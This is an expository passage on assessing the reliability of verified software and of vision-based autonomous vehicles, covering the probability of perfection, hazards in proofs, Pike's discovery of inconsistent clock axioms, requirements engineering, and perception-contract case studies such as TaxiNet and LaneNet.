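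The same limit applies to any length of service, so it is useful for systems with long lives. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90 per cent sure that it will survive them all, an assessor could show that it fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 tests by the 3/n rule. A 90 per cent probability of perfection gives the same assurance, and this assurance still holds if the mix of demands changes, because a program with no faults does not fail on any demand.

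However, Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that regulators or the public would accept this claim alone. A program with a 90 per cent probability of perfection might, if it is imperfect, fail on one flight in a hundred. Regulators and the public would want some evidence from testing that the program would rarely fail even if it were imperfect.

### What can be wrong with a proof

To assign a probability of perfection to verified software, an assessor has to consider how a proof can mislead. Rushby lists the hazards and suggests probabilities for three of them. His figures are for a small program that monitors or backs up a larger one.

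| Hazard | Remedy | Rushby's figure |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers misunderstood the requirements or the surroundings | Review the safety case for the whole system | None |
| The formal statements contradict one another, so anything follows from them | Construct an example that satisfies them all | None needed |
| The formal statements are consistent but do not mean what the engineers intended | Try to prove things that ought to follow, and run the specification as a program | 1 in 10,000 |
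| The proof has gaps, for example between a verified design and the code that runs | Verify more of the system, and test the code on the real machine | 1 in 10,000 |
| The verification program accepts a false proof | Use a small or verified proof checker | 1 in 100,000 or less |

These figures add up to 2.1 in 10,000 by Adams's bound. Rushby bases the ranking on personal experience. Of the three hazards with a figure, he considers mistakes in the formal statements the greatest danger, and he cites a study in which automated analysis found flaws in most of a set of specifications that people had written without it. Others have found flaws in his own specifications, although none invalidated a theorem. He puts faults in the verification program last because he knew of no false result from a major system that anyone had relied on elsewhere. That record is for mature theorem provers. Programs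 that verify neural networks are newer, and most of those in the main track of the 2026 contest incurred penalties.

Rushby gives no figure for the most important hazard, misunderstood requirements and assumptions, which he thinks are the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He leaves them out because an error there undermines the safety case for the whole system, not only the verified program. For the braking car, this hazard includes everything that could be wrong with the premises about the road, the brakes and the camera. A total of 2.1 in 10,000 would therefore measure confidence only in the step from the theorem to the program, and the engineers would have to add their uncertainty about the physical premises.

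Rushby also recommends thorough testing of verified software, partly because tests check the assumptions behind the proof. He notes that his hazards closely resemble Fetzer's 1988 objections, but unlike Fetzer, he concludes that engineers can reduce them to a level that suits the risk, and need not eliminate or ignore them.

### Two channels

The probability of perfection is especially useful when a simple system backs up a complicated one. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and does not rely on software. Littlewood and Rushby developed their theory from the problem of assessing this pair.

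As with several versions of one program, an assessor cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the two channels, A and B, because some demands are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that B is imperfect instead of its failure rate:

1. The pair fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, and does not depend on which demand arises. Given the two probabilities, learning that B is imperfect makes A no more likely to fail on this demand.
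3. The probability of both is therefore the product of the two probabilities.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This figure is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

In practice the assessor doesn't know the two probabilities, and opinions about them may be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure that the channels share:

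P(failure) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. With the figures above, the total is 2 in 100,000. A tester would need about 150,000 clean trials of the pair to support the same bound directly, but 3,000 clean trials of A would support A's share of the claim.

A common cause can make a backup useless. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines over Europe in 2005, with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft relied on whichever appeared healthier. That computer could no longer send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but another computer ignored its warning unless both control computers had failed. The designers' mistake about how to judge a computer's health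 therefore disabled both the fuel control and its backup.

Suppose the braking car has a complicated driving system and a small verified emergency brake, and both rely on the same camera. A bad estimate would then affect both, so C has to include the camera's errors. The 100,000 recorded approaches only let us bound the rate of those errors at 4 in 100,000, which is already twice the total in the example above. Proving more about the emergency brake would not help, but giving it a separate radar might.

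### Learning from operation without failure

An assessor can revise a probability of perfection as evidence arrives. Let P be the initial probability that a program is perfect, and suppose that if it is imperfect, it fails on each demand with probability q. After t independent demands without a failure, the probability of perfection is

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ).

Suppose P, the prior probability that the program is perfect, is 0.5, and the program handles 3,000 demands without failing. If q, an imperfect program's probability of failing on each demand, is 1 in 1,000, the probability of perfection rises to 95 per cent, since an imperfect program would probably have failed by then. If q is one in a million, it rises only to 50.1 per cent. The assessor rarely knows q, and a program with an extremely small q would have produced the same record as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues report from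 their earlier work that, in the worst case, confidence in perfection does not rise even after an endless series of successes.

For most purposes this does not matter, because a program that fails once in a million demands will probably survive the next 3,000 as well. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore predict future operation instead of perfection, and choose the value of q that makes the prediction worst. That value is intermediate, because the test would probably have exposed a fault with a large q, and a fault with a tiny q will probably stay hidden. With P at 0.5 and 3,000 clean demands, the worst value is about 1 in 3,400, which gives the program an 83 per cent chance of handling another 3,000 without failure. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, for the same P, no other assumption about how often imperfect programs fail gives a lower prediction.

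Their formula gives the following results when the future period is as long as the clean record:

| Initial probability of perfection | Worst-case chance of no failure in the future period |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 per cent |
| 0.5 | 83 per cent |
| 0.9 | 97 per cent |
| 0.99 | 99.7 per cent |

In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an assessor with no initial opinion could give only even odds, so a well-founded 0.9 is a large improvement. Over longer future periods, the worst-case chance falls back towards P.

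A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because it matches what careful engineers do. When a supposedly faultless product fails, they normally withdraw it and look for the fault.

Zhao and colleagues replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability so small that nobody is likely to notice the difference. If a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand gives it a 99 per cent chance of never failing. Tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection more easily than in perfection, because programs with tiny failure probabilities also count as quasi-perfect.

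### The objection that the starting probability is a judgement

A critic can object that all these results depend on a number somebody made up. If an assessor starts with a 90 per cent probability of perfection, the final figure will naturally be high. The proponents concede much of this. Littlewood and Rushby wrote that nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and may never learn their true failure rates.

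One reply is to use the worst-case method, which requires only P from assessors, not a full set of opinions about how often an imperfect program fails. Such opinions can mislead even when they seem cautious. For example, an assessor might treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for an imperfect program, and so expect it to fail on half of all demands on average. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this assumption makes the assessor overconfident after the program passes a short test, because a program that bad would have failed almost immediately.

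Another approach is to choose pessimistic numbers. Littlewood and Rushby used 1 in 100 for the probability of imperfection in their example, although they thought values as low as 1 in 10,000 could be credible. The results may be too weak to justify using a system, but *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* suggests they can still help engineers and regulators resist claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

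These precautions limit the damage from a bad judgement but do not provide evidence for P. Strigini and Povyakalo would look for that evidence in earlier products. A company might have used the same methods on a series of similar programs, all of which ran for years without trouble. It cannot know that those programs were perfect, but it may have good reason to think their failure probabilities were close to zero, and the worst-case method also works with that weaker claim. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that few organisations have collected such data. Rushby's *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes experiments to test the whole theory, from confidence in the absence of faults to predictions of operation without failure.

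The critic is right that evidence from earlier products is also statistical, but it comes from a sample of programs, which a tester who only runs the present system and counts its failures doesn't use. Without such evidence, or another good reason to choose a value for P, a probability of perfection adds nothing to the test record, and the assessor has only the 3/n bound from testing.

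## Surveys of published proofs: whether the premises are stated and tested

Engineers can test a premise only if somebody has written it down. Defenders of formal verification say that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. Li and colleagues examined how far researchers do this in practice by recording what each of 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems assumed.

### A survey of 104 papers

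The papers date from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in three steps:

1. They marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and anything the paper said about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume", and left out statements too vague to turn out false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably.
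2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags for its subject, such as timing or perception, and tried to write it as a formula.
3. They grouped the tags into four categories.

An assumption can have several tags, so the shares below are shares of 637 tags, not of the 423 assumptions.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
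| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, simulators and other tools | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, limits of the controls, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Two categories, how the model simplifies the system and how accurate it is, account for almost half of the tags. About 4 per cent, or some 25 tags, are for assumptions specific to neural networks. Papers that used a network usually treated it as a generic mathematical object, such as a smooth function.

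Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Assumptions about perception were proportionally less common for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or about whether a workable control action exists. Li and colleagues had expected many safety guarantees to rest on such assumptions, since a missed obstacle can cause a crash. Assumptions about sensors were also scarce, even where the guarantee depended directly on measurements. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers often leave such assumptions implicit. By contrast, they note, a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay requires an explicit limit on lost measurements, such as at most k lost in any m consecutive measurements.

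They make four recommendations:

1. Say whether each guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, report the shape and size of the set of permitted starting states.
2. State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and show how the result changes as they are relaxed.
3. Report measurable properties of any neural network, such as how fast its output can change, and test variants of the system in which only the network differs.
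4. Identify each source of randomness and the risk accepted from it.

For the last of these they propose a standard form:

Pr(data) [ Pr(runs) [the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over the system's runs, and the outer one is over the data the engineers collected. With α at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, the statement means that in at least 95 per cent of repeated data collections, the guarantee would hold on at least 999 runs in 1,000.

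The braking car shows why it helps to report how a result changes when its premises change. The proof assumes a camera error of at most 3 m and a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². If the error could be 5 m, the car would have only 34 m to stop and would travel 10 m of that during the delay. It would then need a deceleration of at least 8.4 m/s² to stop in the remaining 24 m. An engineer who knows this can decide whether to improve the camera or the brakes, or to trigger the brakes earlier.

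### How much the survey can support

The survey gives some evidence against the claim that proofs make assumptions explicit, but less than its percentages suggest. A paper may need ten statements to describe its model and only one to bound the camera's error, so a low share of assumptions about perception does not show that papers left any out. Li and colleagues also labelled both explicit and implicit assumptions but did not count them separately, so readers cannot calculate what fraction the papers stated.

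Some of the pattern may come from how the papers were chosen and tagged. The survey used a keyword search for papers with explicit guarantees, which by its own account probably favoured modelling and verification over work on perception. It excluded research on human interaction, which helps to explain why assumptions about human behaviour were rare. According to the survey, its broadest tag may also have included assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks. Two people coded 10 to 20 per cent of the material as a check, but the survey gives no figure for how often they agreed. Researchers short of space may also leave out assumptions that the engineers of a real system have written down elsewhere.

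For each assumption, Li and colleagues recorded the wording, a formula, the guarantees it supported and the consequences of its failure. They did not record whether anyone had compared the assumption with a real system, so the survey provides no figures on testing.

People who construct such proofs describe a similar problem. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that verification of vehicles typically assumes that the system knows where the relevant obstacles are, at least within some error; that the designer knows what every vehicle might do; and that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. They add that safety rules often contain such assumptions implicitly. For example, a rule about when a car may accelerate comes from solving equations of motion that do not appear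 in the rule.

### What a proof checker detects

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. An *axiom* is a statement that the user tells the program to accept without proof. Readers of an informal proof may supply a missing premise without noticing, but a checker cannot. If an engineer leaves out the premise about deceleration, the checker rejects the step concluding that the braking distance is at most 25 m, because no axiom specifies the car's deceleration.

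A proof checker exposes missing premises only about what the engineer has chosen to represent. If the engineer writes an obstacle's position as a fixed number, the notation already assumes that the obstacle stands still, so this assumption doesn't appear in the list of premises. If the engineer writes the position as a function of time instead, the proof fails until someone adds that premise.

A checker also cannot verify what a symbol refers to. In one example from Fulton and colleagues, a car must not pass a stop sign at position m. The proof takes m as given, but a real car has to find the sign in its camera images. Even a familiar word like "distance" can be ambiguous. Suppose the engineers of the braking car measure distance from the camera, which is 1.5 m behind the front bumper. All five premises may be true of distances measured that way, and the proof is valid. But when the camera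 is 36 m from the obstacle, the bumper is only 34.5 m away, and the car may need 35 m to stop.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, recommends guarding against this by writing down in ordinary language what each basic term refers to, and by using basic terms only for things that people can recognise reliably. He warns that common words may not qualify. In a system for managing an airline, for example, it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a "flight". He adds that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In *The Dangerous "All" in Specifications*, Berry and Kamsties examine certain sentences containing "all" that two other researchers had called dangerous because they are usually untrue. Berry and Kamsties found that these sentences all describe how the world is, rather than how someone wants it to be. Most empirical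 premises have this form, including the premise that full braking always slows the car by at least 8 m/s².

### A contradiction in a checked proof

A proof checker can accept a proof whose axioms contradict one another. This happened with the proof in John Rushby's *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms* (1999), which deals with groups of computers that keep their clocks nearly synchronised and act according to a timetable. Rushby proved that a design for perfectly synchronised computers can be carried over to such a system, and he checked the proof with a program called PVS. The proof rested on four main assumptions about clocks and messages.

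One of them limits how far a clock may drift. If C(t) is what the clock shows at true time t, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, then for all times t₁ and t₂:

(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂) ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ (1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)

No two readings can satisfy this condition when ρ is 0.1, t₁ is 0 and t₂ is 10, because the difference between them would have to be at least −9 and at most −11.

Pike pointed this out in *A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification* (2005) and suggested requiring t₁ to be no earlier than t₂. But the axiom was still inconsistent, because these clocks count whole ticks and the axiom required the reading to change by between 0.45 and 0.55 over half a tick. Pike therefore rounded the limits to whole numbers. He also had to allow negative readings, since true time in the model has no beginning and a clock that has always been running cannot have a lowest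 reading.

Another axiom required a clock to show a higher number at every later instant, but a ticking clock shows the same number between ticks. An axiom about messages implied that a message received at one moment had been sent at every moment in a preceding interval. Other axioms ruled out sending twice in so short a time.

Contradictory axioms are dangerous because anything follows from them. The drift axiom implies that −9 is at most −11 (call this P). Then "P or the car stops" also follows, because an "or" statement is true if either part is. But P is false by arithmetic, so the car stops. The same steps prove that the car does not stop. The argument is still valid, because its axioms can never all be true. At least one axiom is certainly false, so the axioms' uncertainties add up to at least 1, and Adams's bound places no limit on the conclusion's uncertainty.

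Rushby's theorem still held because his proofs did not use the contradictions. Pike was concerned because the axioms were meant for reuse, and someone less expert might have relied on them to prove something false.

Pike (2007), in *Modeling Time-Triggered Protocols and Verifying Their Real-Time Schedules*, described how he found the problem. He was verifying a system at NASA and had added his own axioms to Rushby's. Worried that he had introduced a contradiction, he tried to construct an example that satisfied all the axioms, and could not. He took some time to realise that the fault was in the original axioms. Referees had overlooked it twice, as had researchers who cited Rushby's paper, including Pike.

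The standard safeguard against contradictory axioms is to give an example in which they all hold. The user gives each symbol a concrete meaning, such as a clock that shows the true time rounded down to a whole number, and the checker confirms that every axiom holds for it. If the axioms implied a contradiction, the contradiction would have to be true of the example, which is impossible. Pike recommends including such a demonstration in every formal verification. For the braking car, it would be enough to describe one approach that satisfies all five premises, say at 15 m/s with an exact camera. This would show that the premises can be true together, but measurements would still be needed to establish whether they are true of a real car.

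Pike credits Rushby for publishing his axioms, without which nobody could have found the errors. The case therefore supports the view that explicit premises help other people find faults. But finding these errors took six years, and the person who found them needed the axioms for his own work. The premises were also easy to test. A digital clock read twice between ticks shows the same number both times, which contradicts one of the axioms.

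### Separating the machine from the world

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it. Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a scheme for them, which they published in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It divides statements into three groups:

- **Requirement (R):** what the customer wants to be true of the world.
- **Domain knowledge (K):** what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
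- **Specification (S):** what the machine must do, in terms of events and conditions that it shares with the world.

Zave and Jackson use "specification" for a description of the machine alone, so they would call "the braking car stops before the obstacle" a requirement. The task is to find a specification S that, together with the domain knowledge K, implies the requirement R.

In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift to stop at the right floor, but the computer can only read a sensor at each floor and switch the motor. According to Jackson's domain knowledge, the sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A computer that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear increased the 8 inches to 10, the lift would stop 1.75 inches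 too high, even though the computer still met its specification.

The scheme places the braking car's camera premise, that the network's estimate is within 3 m of the true distance, in K, with the brakes and the road. Although the network is software, this premise cannot belong to S, because the computer has no access to the true distance. Engineers cannot establish it from the code alone.

Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions that Zave and Jackson set for completing the work:

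1. The customer agrees that R expresses what they want.
2. People have checked informally that K is true of the world.
3. S mentions only what the machine shares with the world, does not constrain the world and does not refer to the future.
4. A proof shows that R follows from K and S.
5. A proof shows that K and S are consistent.

The fifth condition would have exposed the contradictory clock axioms. The second requires people to examine the world.

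Some domain knowledge also depends on maintenance to stay true. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) presents an example about train doors from the researcher Axel van Lamsweerde. He separates facts that hold whatever anyone does, such as that a train is moving only if its speed is not zero, from assumptions about the sensor and the actuator (the device that carries out the computer's commands). He generally treats such assumptions as demands on those components. The premise about the car's brakes is also a demand, because it stays true only if someone replaces worn tyres.

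### Lists of assumptions without a proof

People can write down assumptions without proving anything. A safety case, the structured argument for acceptable risk that Waymo uses to approve new software, can list every premise about the braking car with the evidence for it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out six conditions for organisations that depend on AI agents they do not fully understand, such as a program that writes security patches. The conditions include explicit assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, assigned responsibility and a visible record of what remains unknown. An organisation could meet all six without proving a theorem, so making assumptions explicit does not distinguish proof from careful documentation.

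A proof adds a check that the listed premises are enough. Suppose a safety case for the braking car lists the same premises with excellent evidence, but the designers have set the trigger at 37 m instead of 39 m. The argument may read just as convincingly, but the car could now be only 34 m from the obstacle when it triggers the brakes, and it may need 35 m to stop. A reviewer will notice this by doing the arithmetic, which is the proof. Koopman and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the original RSS following distance, which was too short for some cars with better brakes than the car ahead.

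A proof can also show that a premise is unnecessary. After Pike corrected the clock axioms, the axiom about later readings followed from the axiom about drift, so it needs no separate evidence. An engineer who has only a list of premises, without a proof, might spend months testing one that doesn't affect the conclusion, or fail to test the one that does.

However, the check covers only the model. A safety case can include possibilities that the model has no symbols for, such as a parked car pulling out or mud covering the camera, without anyone first having to express them as formulas. It can also include the proof as evidence that the listed premises suffice, alongside the evidence that those premises are true.

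## Case studies: proofs about vehicles that see through neural networks

In the proof about the braking car, the premise with the weakest support is that every camera estimate is within 3 m of the true distance. People who defend proofs because they show where evidence is needed would consider this result useful, since engineers now know which component to study and how accurate it has to be. Researchers have produced similar proofs for a taxiing aircraft, a lane-keeping car, a farm robot, a racing car and an underwater vehicle. In each case, they proved something about how the controller behaves in a model and used data to support a premise about the sensors.

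### An aircraft that follows a painted line

TaxiNet is a neural network that uses a picture of an airport taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle at which it points. In an experimental system, a controller uses these two estimates to steer. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues asked how wrong the network could be without endangering the aircraft. They count the aircraft as safe if it stays within 8 m of the centre line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it.

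The analysis left the camera and the network out of the model and let the estimates take any value at any moment. A program then found every sequence of estimates that would make the controller steer the aircraft into a violation. Removing those sequences leaves the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on perception that still guarantees the model's safety. Any network that breaks this condition can cause a violation.

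The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right, and three of the nine outputs lead to each command. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand strip, more than 2.7 m from the centre line, and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. In the model, going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would take it past 35 degrees, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left if the network gives the correct output, "right strip, pointing right", but also if the output is "centre strip, pointing right" or "right strip, pointing straight". The network can therefore be wrong by one step in position or heading, but not both.

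The same reasoning gives a requirement for each situation. The right-hand side of the taxiway is a mirror image of the left.

| True situation | Safe commands | Outputs the network may give |
|---|---|---|
| Centre strip, pointing straight | Any | All 9 |
| Centre strip, pointing left | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Left strip, pointing straight | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Left strip, pointing left | Right | 3 of 9 |

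An ordinary accuracy test counts every wrong estimate as an error, but the table shows that a single wrong estimate does no immediate harm when the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight. Testers should therefore concentrate on pictures taken near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. Finer models take longer to analyse but remain manageable. With 101 strips, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, and the program found the weakest assumption in 82 seconds.

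The remaining premise is that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered this infeasible to prove, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe the camera and the changing conditions precisely enough. They proposed a monitor to check the assumption while the aircraft moves. The aircraft's true position may be unavailable, so they derived a stricter version of the assumption that depends only on the network's outputs. In the model, the aircraft starts in the centre strip, pointing straight, and each command has a definite effect. The monitor can therefore infer the aircraft's position and reject any output that would lead to an unsafe command there.

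A second program confirmed that the model with this monitor never violates the specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's results on 11,108 pictures to estimate how often the monitor would reject an output. They calculated that the probability of at least one rejection approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but rises more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they compared. In the model, the aircraft therefore stays safe even with a poor camera network, though it may stop too often to be useful.

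### Measuring how often a camera meets its target

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, measured how often a camera network stays within the error that a proof can tolerate. They simulated a small electric car driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each picture, and further code works out the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle at which it points. The specification is that the car stays in its lane. The method has four steps:

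1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into regions. The study covered positions up to 1.2 m from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the direction of the lane, and used 40, 80 or 160 regions.
2. In each region, compare the estimates with the true values and fit a linear formula to them. This captures any consistent bias.
3. Calculate how far an estimate can stray from the formula before the controller, acting on it, breaks the invariant. Here the invariant is that the car's combined error in position and heading never grows from one step to the next.
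4. Take new pictures and count how many of the estimates stay within that limit. This fraction is the *precision*.

The first three steps produce an approximate model of the camera with which the car is provably safe. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the controller's code against this model, using a program-analysis tool. The fourth step measures how well the model fits the actual network. If N is the number of pictures in a region and p̂ is the measured precision, then with confidence 1 − δ the true precision is at least

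p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

Each region had at least 300 pictures, so at 90 per cent confidence the term after the minus sign is at most 0.062. A measured precision of 95 per cent therefore supports a claim of about 89 per cent.

With the most regions, precision was over 90 per cent in several of them. It was low when the car was well centred and aligned, and also when it was far to one side and pointing further out. Precision was low in the middle because of the choice of invariant. A perfectly centred car has no error, so any mistaken correction makes its error grow, and only a perfect estimate satisfies the invariant. When Hsieh and colleagues allowed the error to grow within a fixed limit, the problem in the middle disappeared, but precision stayed low in the outer corners, where wrong estimates from the camera images can actually take the car out of its lane. LaneNet's average accuracy would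 not have revealed this difference between the middle and the corners.

The pattern was much the same for a farm robot that used a different network and controller to drive between rows of crops 76 cm apart. For the car, precision also improved when the tests covered only two-lane roads instead of a mixture of two-, four- and six-lane roads. Engineers can therefore get better support for the premise by accepting a narrower range of use.

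Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the precision as a probability that the whole car is safe. They sampled positions and surroundings evenly, but a car in service may meet them in quite different proportions. A precision of 90 per cent is also modest, because the car makes ten estimates a second and, on average, one would fall outside the limit every second. The theorem would then not cover the drive.

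### How researchers derive and test a perception contract

The limits in that study extend the same distance in every direction around a central value. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, used the same car and robot but allowed more complicated conditions. They split the safety argument into the claim that the network meets its contract and the claim that the vehicle is safe if it does. Established methods can prove the second claim, but the first, they write, "cannot be formally proven", because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true positions.

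To prove that the estimates are correct, and not only robust, a verification program would need a formula describing every image the camera could record from a given position, such as 60 cm left of the lane's centre. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to write such formulas for small artificial worlds. In one, researchers modelled a road scene as a collection of triangles and the camera as a geometric projection, then calculated the resulting images exactly. Their largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse. Such a proof needs no premise about the network's accuracy, but it does need the premise that the real road and camera match the artificial ones.

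Astorga and colleagues derive a contract from pictures with known true positions:

1. Run the network on the pictures. Label each estimate acceptable if the controller can act on it without breaking the invariant, and unacceptable otherwise.
2. A learning program proposes a rule that separates the acceptable estimates from the unacceptable ones.
3. A solver searches for a true position and an estimate that satisfy the rule but would break the invariant.
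4. If the solver finds such a pair, add it to the unacceptable examples and return to step 2. If there is none, the rule is a contract.

The data determine which rule the program proposes, and the solver's search proves that the rule is sufficient. One contract applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Let e be the error in position, in metres, plus the error in heading, in radians, counting errors that steer the car further left as positive. If e is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). If e is larger, it must still be below 0.415, and the heading estimate must satisfy a further condition. Errors that steer the car back towards the centre are acceptable in this region. Few engineers would derive such a rule by hand, and a single bound like the braking car's 3 m would have to be stricter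 than necessary in some situations.

The training set for the car contained 24,144 pictures in 40 regions. Astorga and colleagues used an invariant that let the car drift slightly near the centre, and required each contract to hold at every speed from 2.5 to 3 m/s. With their more detailed rules, they found contracts for all 40 regions. But in 10 of them, the network had produced unacceptable estimates for some of the training pictures. For example, when the car is at the edge of the road and pointing outwards, the network often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. In those 10 regions, the contract describes how a better network would have to behave.

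To test the contracts, they simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 estimates, and checked whether each estimate satisfied the contract and whether it preserved the invariant. With the relaxed invariant, the two checks gave the same result for about 99.9 per cent of estimates in regions where all the training estimates had been acceptable, and for 80 to 89 per cent in the other regions. They also call this figure "precision", but it is not comparable with the precision in the earlier study. It measures how well the contract separates acceptable from unacceptable estimates, not how often the network meets the contract.

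The solver works with approximations and sometimes reports false counterexamples. When it found only false ones, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

A contract can also reveal a mistake that did no harm at the time. In one picture, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes but LaneNet detected only two, so the controller held its course instead of steering right. At low speed the car still satisfied the invariant, and someone who watched only where the car went would have recorded no fault. The estimate still violates the contract, because it would have broken the invariant at a higher speed.

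The survey by Mitra and colleagues describes a study of automated landing that used contracts to find safe operating conditions. The researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles and tried to find a contract that fitted the camera's data and kept the aircraft safe. If there was none, they narrowed the range and tried again. The resulting range can serve as a condition of use, which a pilot can check more easily than the error of a neural network.

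### A racing car and its faulty distance readings

The studies above tested perception mainly in simulators or on stored pictures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, put verified controllers on a small physical model car that drives along corridors. The car senses the walls by *lidar*, which measures distances with a laser, and a neural network converts the readings directly into steering. They trained a dozen networks and tried to prove that each would take the car round a corner without hitting a wall. The verification programs could handle about 40 laser rays, but a typical scan has 1,081.

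On the real car, verification correlated strongly with safe driving where the surroundings resembled the model. Elsewhere, faulty lidar readings caused trouble. A shiny surface can deflect a laser ray so that no echo returns, and the reading looks like open space. The model calculated every reading from the corridor's geometry, so the false premise was that real readings would match that geometry.

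This case only partly supports the reply about localisation. As with the braking car, a crash meant that a premise was false, and investigators could check the readings, the car's motion and the shape of the corridor in turn. However, the researchers discovered the lidar fault by driving the car, not from the proof, which included nothing about shiny surfaces. A tester who had never seen the proof could have found the same fault from the lidar readings, but would also have had to consider whether the network steers badly when its readings are correct.

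The diagnosis also affects what the next model should contain. Mitra and colleagues describe a later method that separates ordinary sensor noise from faults such as reflected lidar rays. Its developers, who tried it on a racing car, used real data to train a classifier that predicts which readings a fault will disturb. They then added the predicted disturbances to the model and verified it again. The new guarantee no longer depends on the lidar being free of such faults, but it does depend on the classifier predicting them faithfully.

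### Watching the premises of an underwater vehicle

If the premises are written down, a vehicle can try to check them during operation. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues explain how this might work for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. The vehicle has to follow the pipeline at a constant distance and avoid obstacles without losing the pipeline. It uses one sonar to look ahead for obstacles and another to look sideways at the pipeline, and neural networks interpret the data from both. The researchers verified a model of the vehicle by reachability analysis and identified six premises.

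Which premises matter depends on whether the vehicle has detected an obstacle:

| Premise | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Matters | Matters |
| It moves as the model predicts | Matters | Matters |
| Its estimates of the pipeline's distance and direction are within a fixed error | Matters | Matters |
| It has not missed an obstacle | Matters | Irrelevant |
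| The obstacle it has detected is real | Irrelevant | Matters |
| Its estimate of the obstacle's distance is within a fixed error | Irrelevant | Matters |

Ruchkin and colleagues explain these dependencies correctly in words, but their formula swaps the premises about missed and false obstacles. A monitor that followed the formula would not check for missed obstacles when the vehicle had detected none, which is the only time missed obstacles matter.

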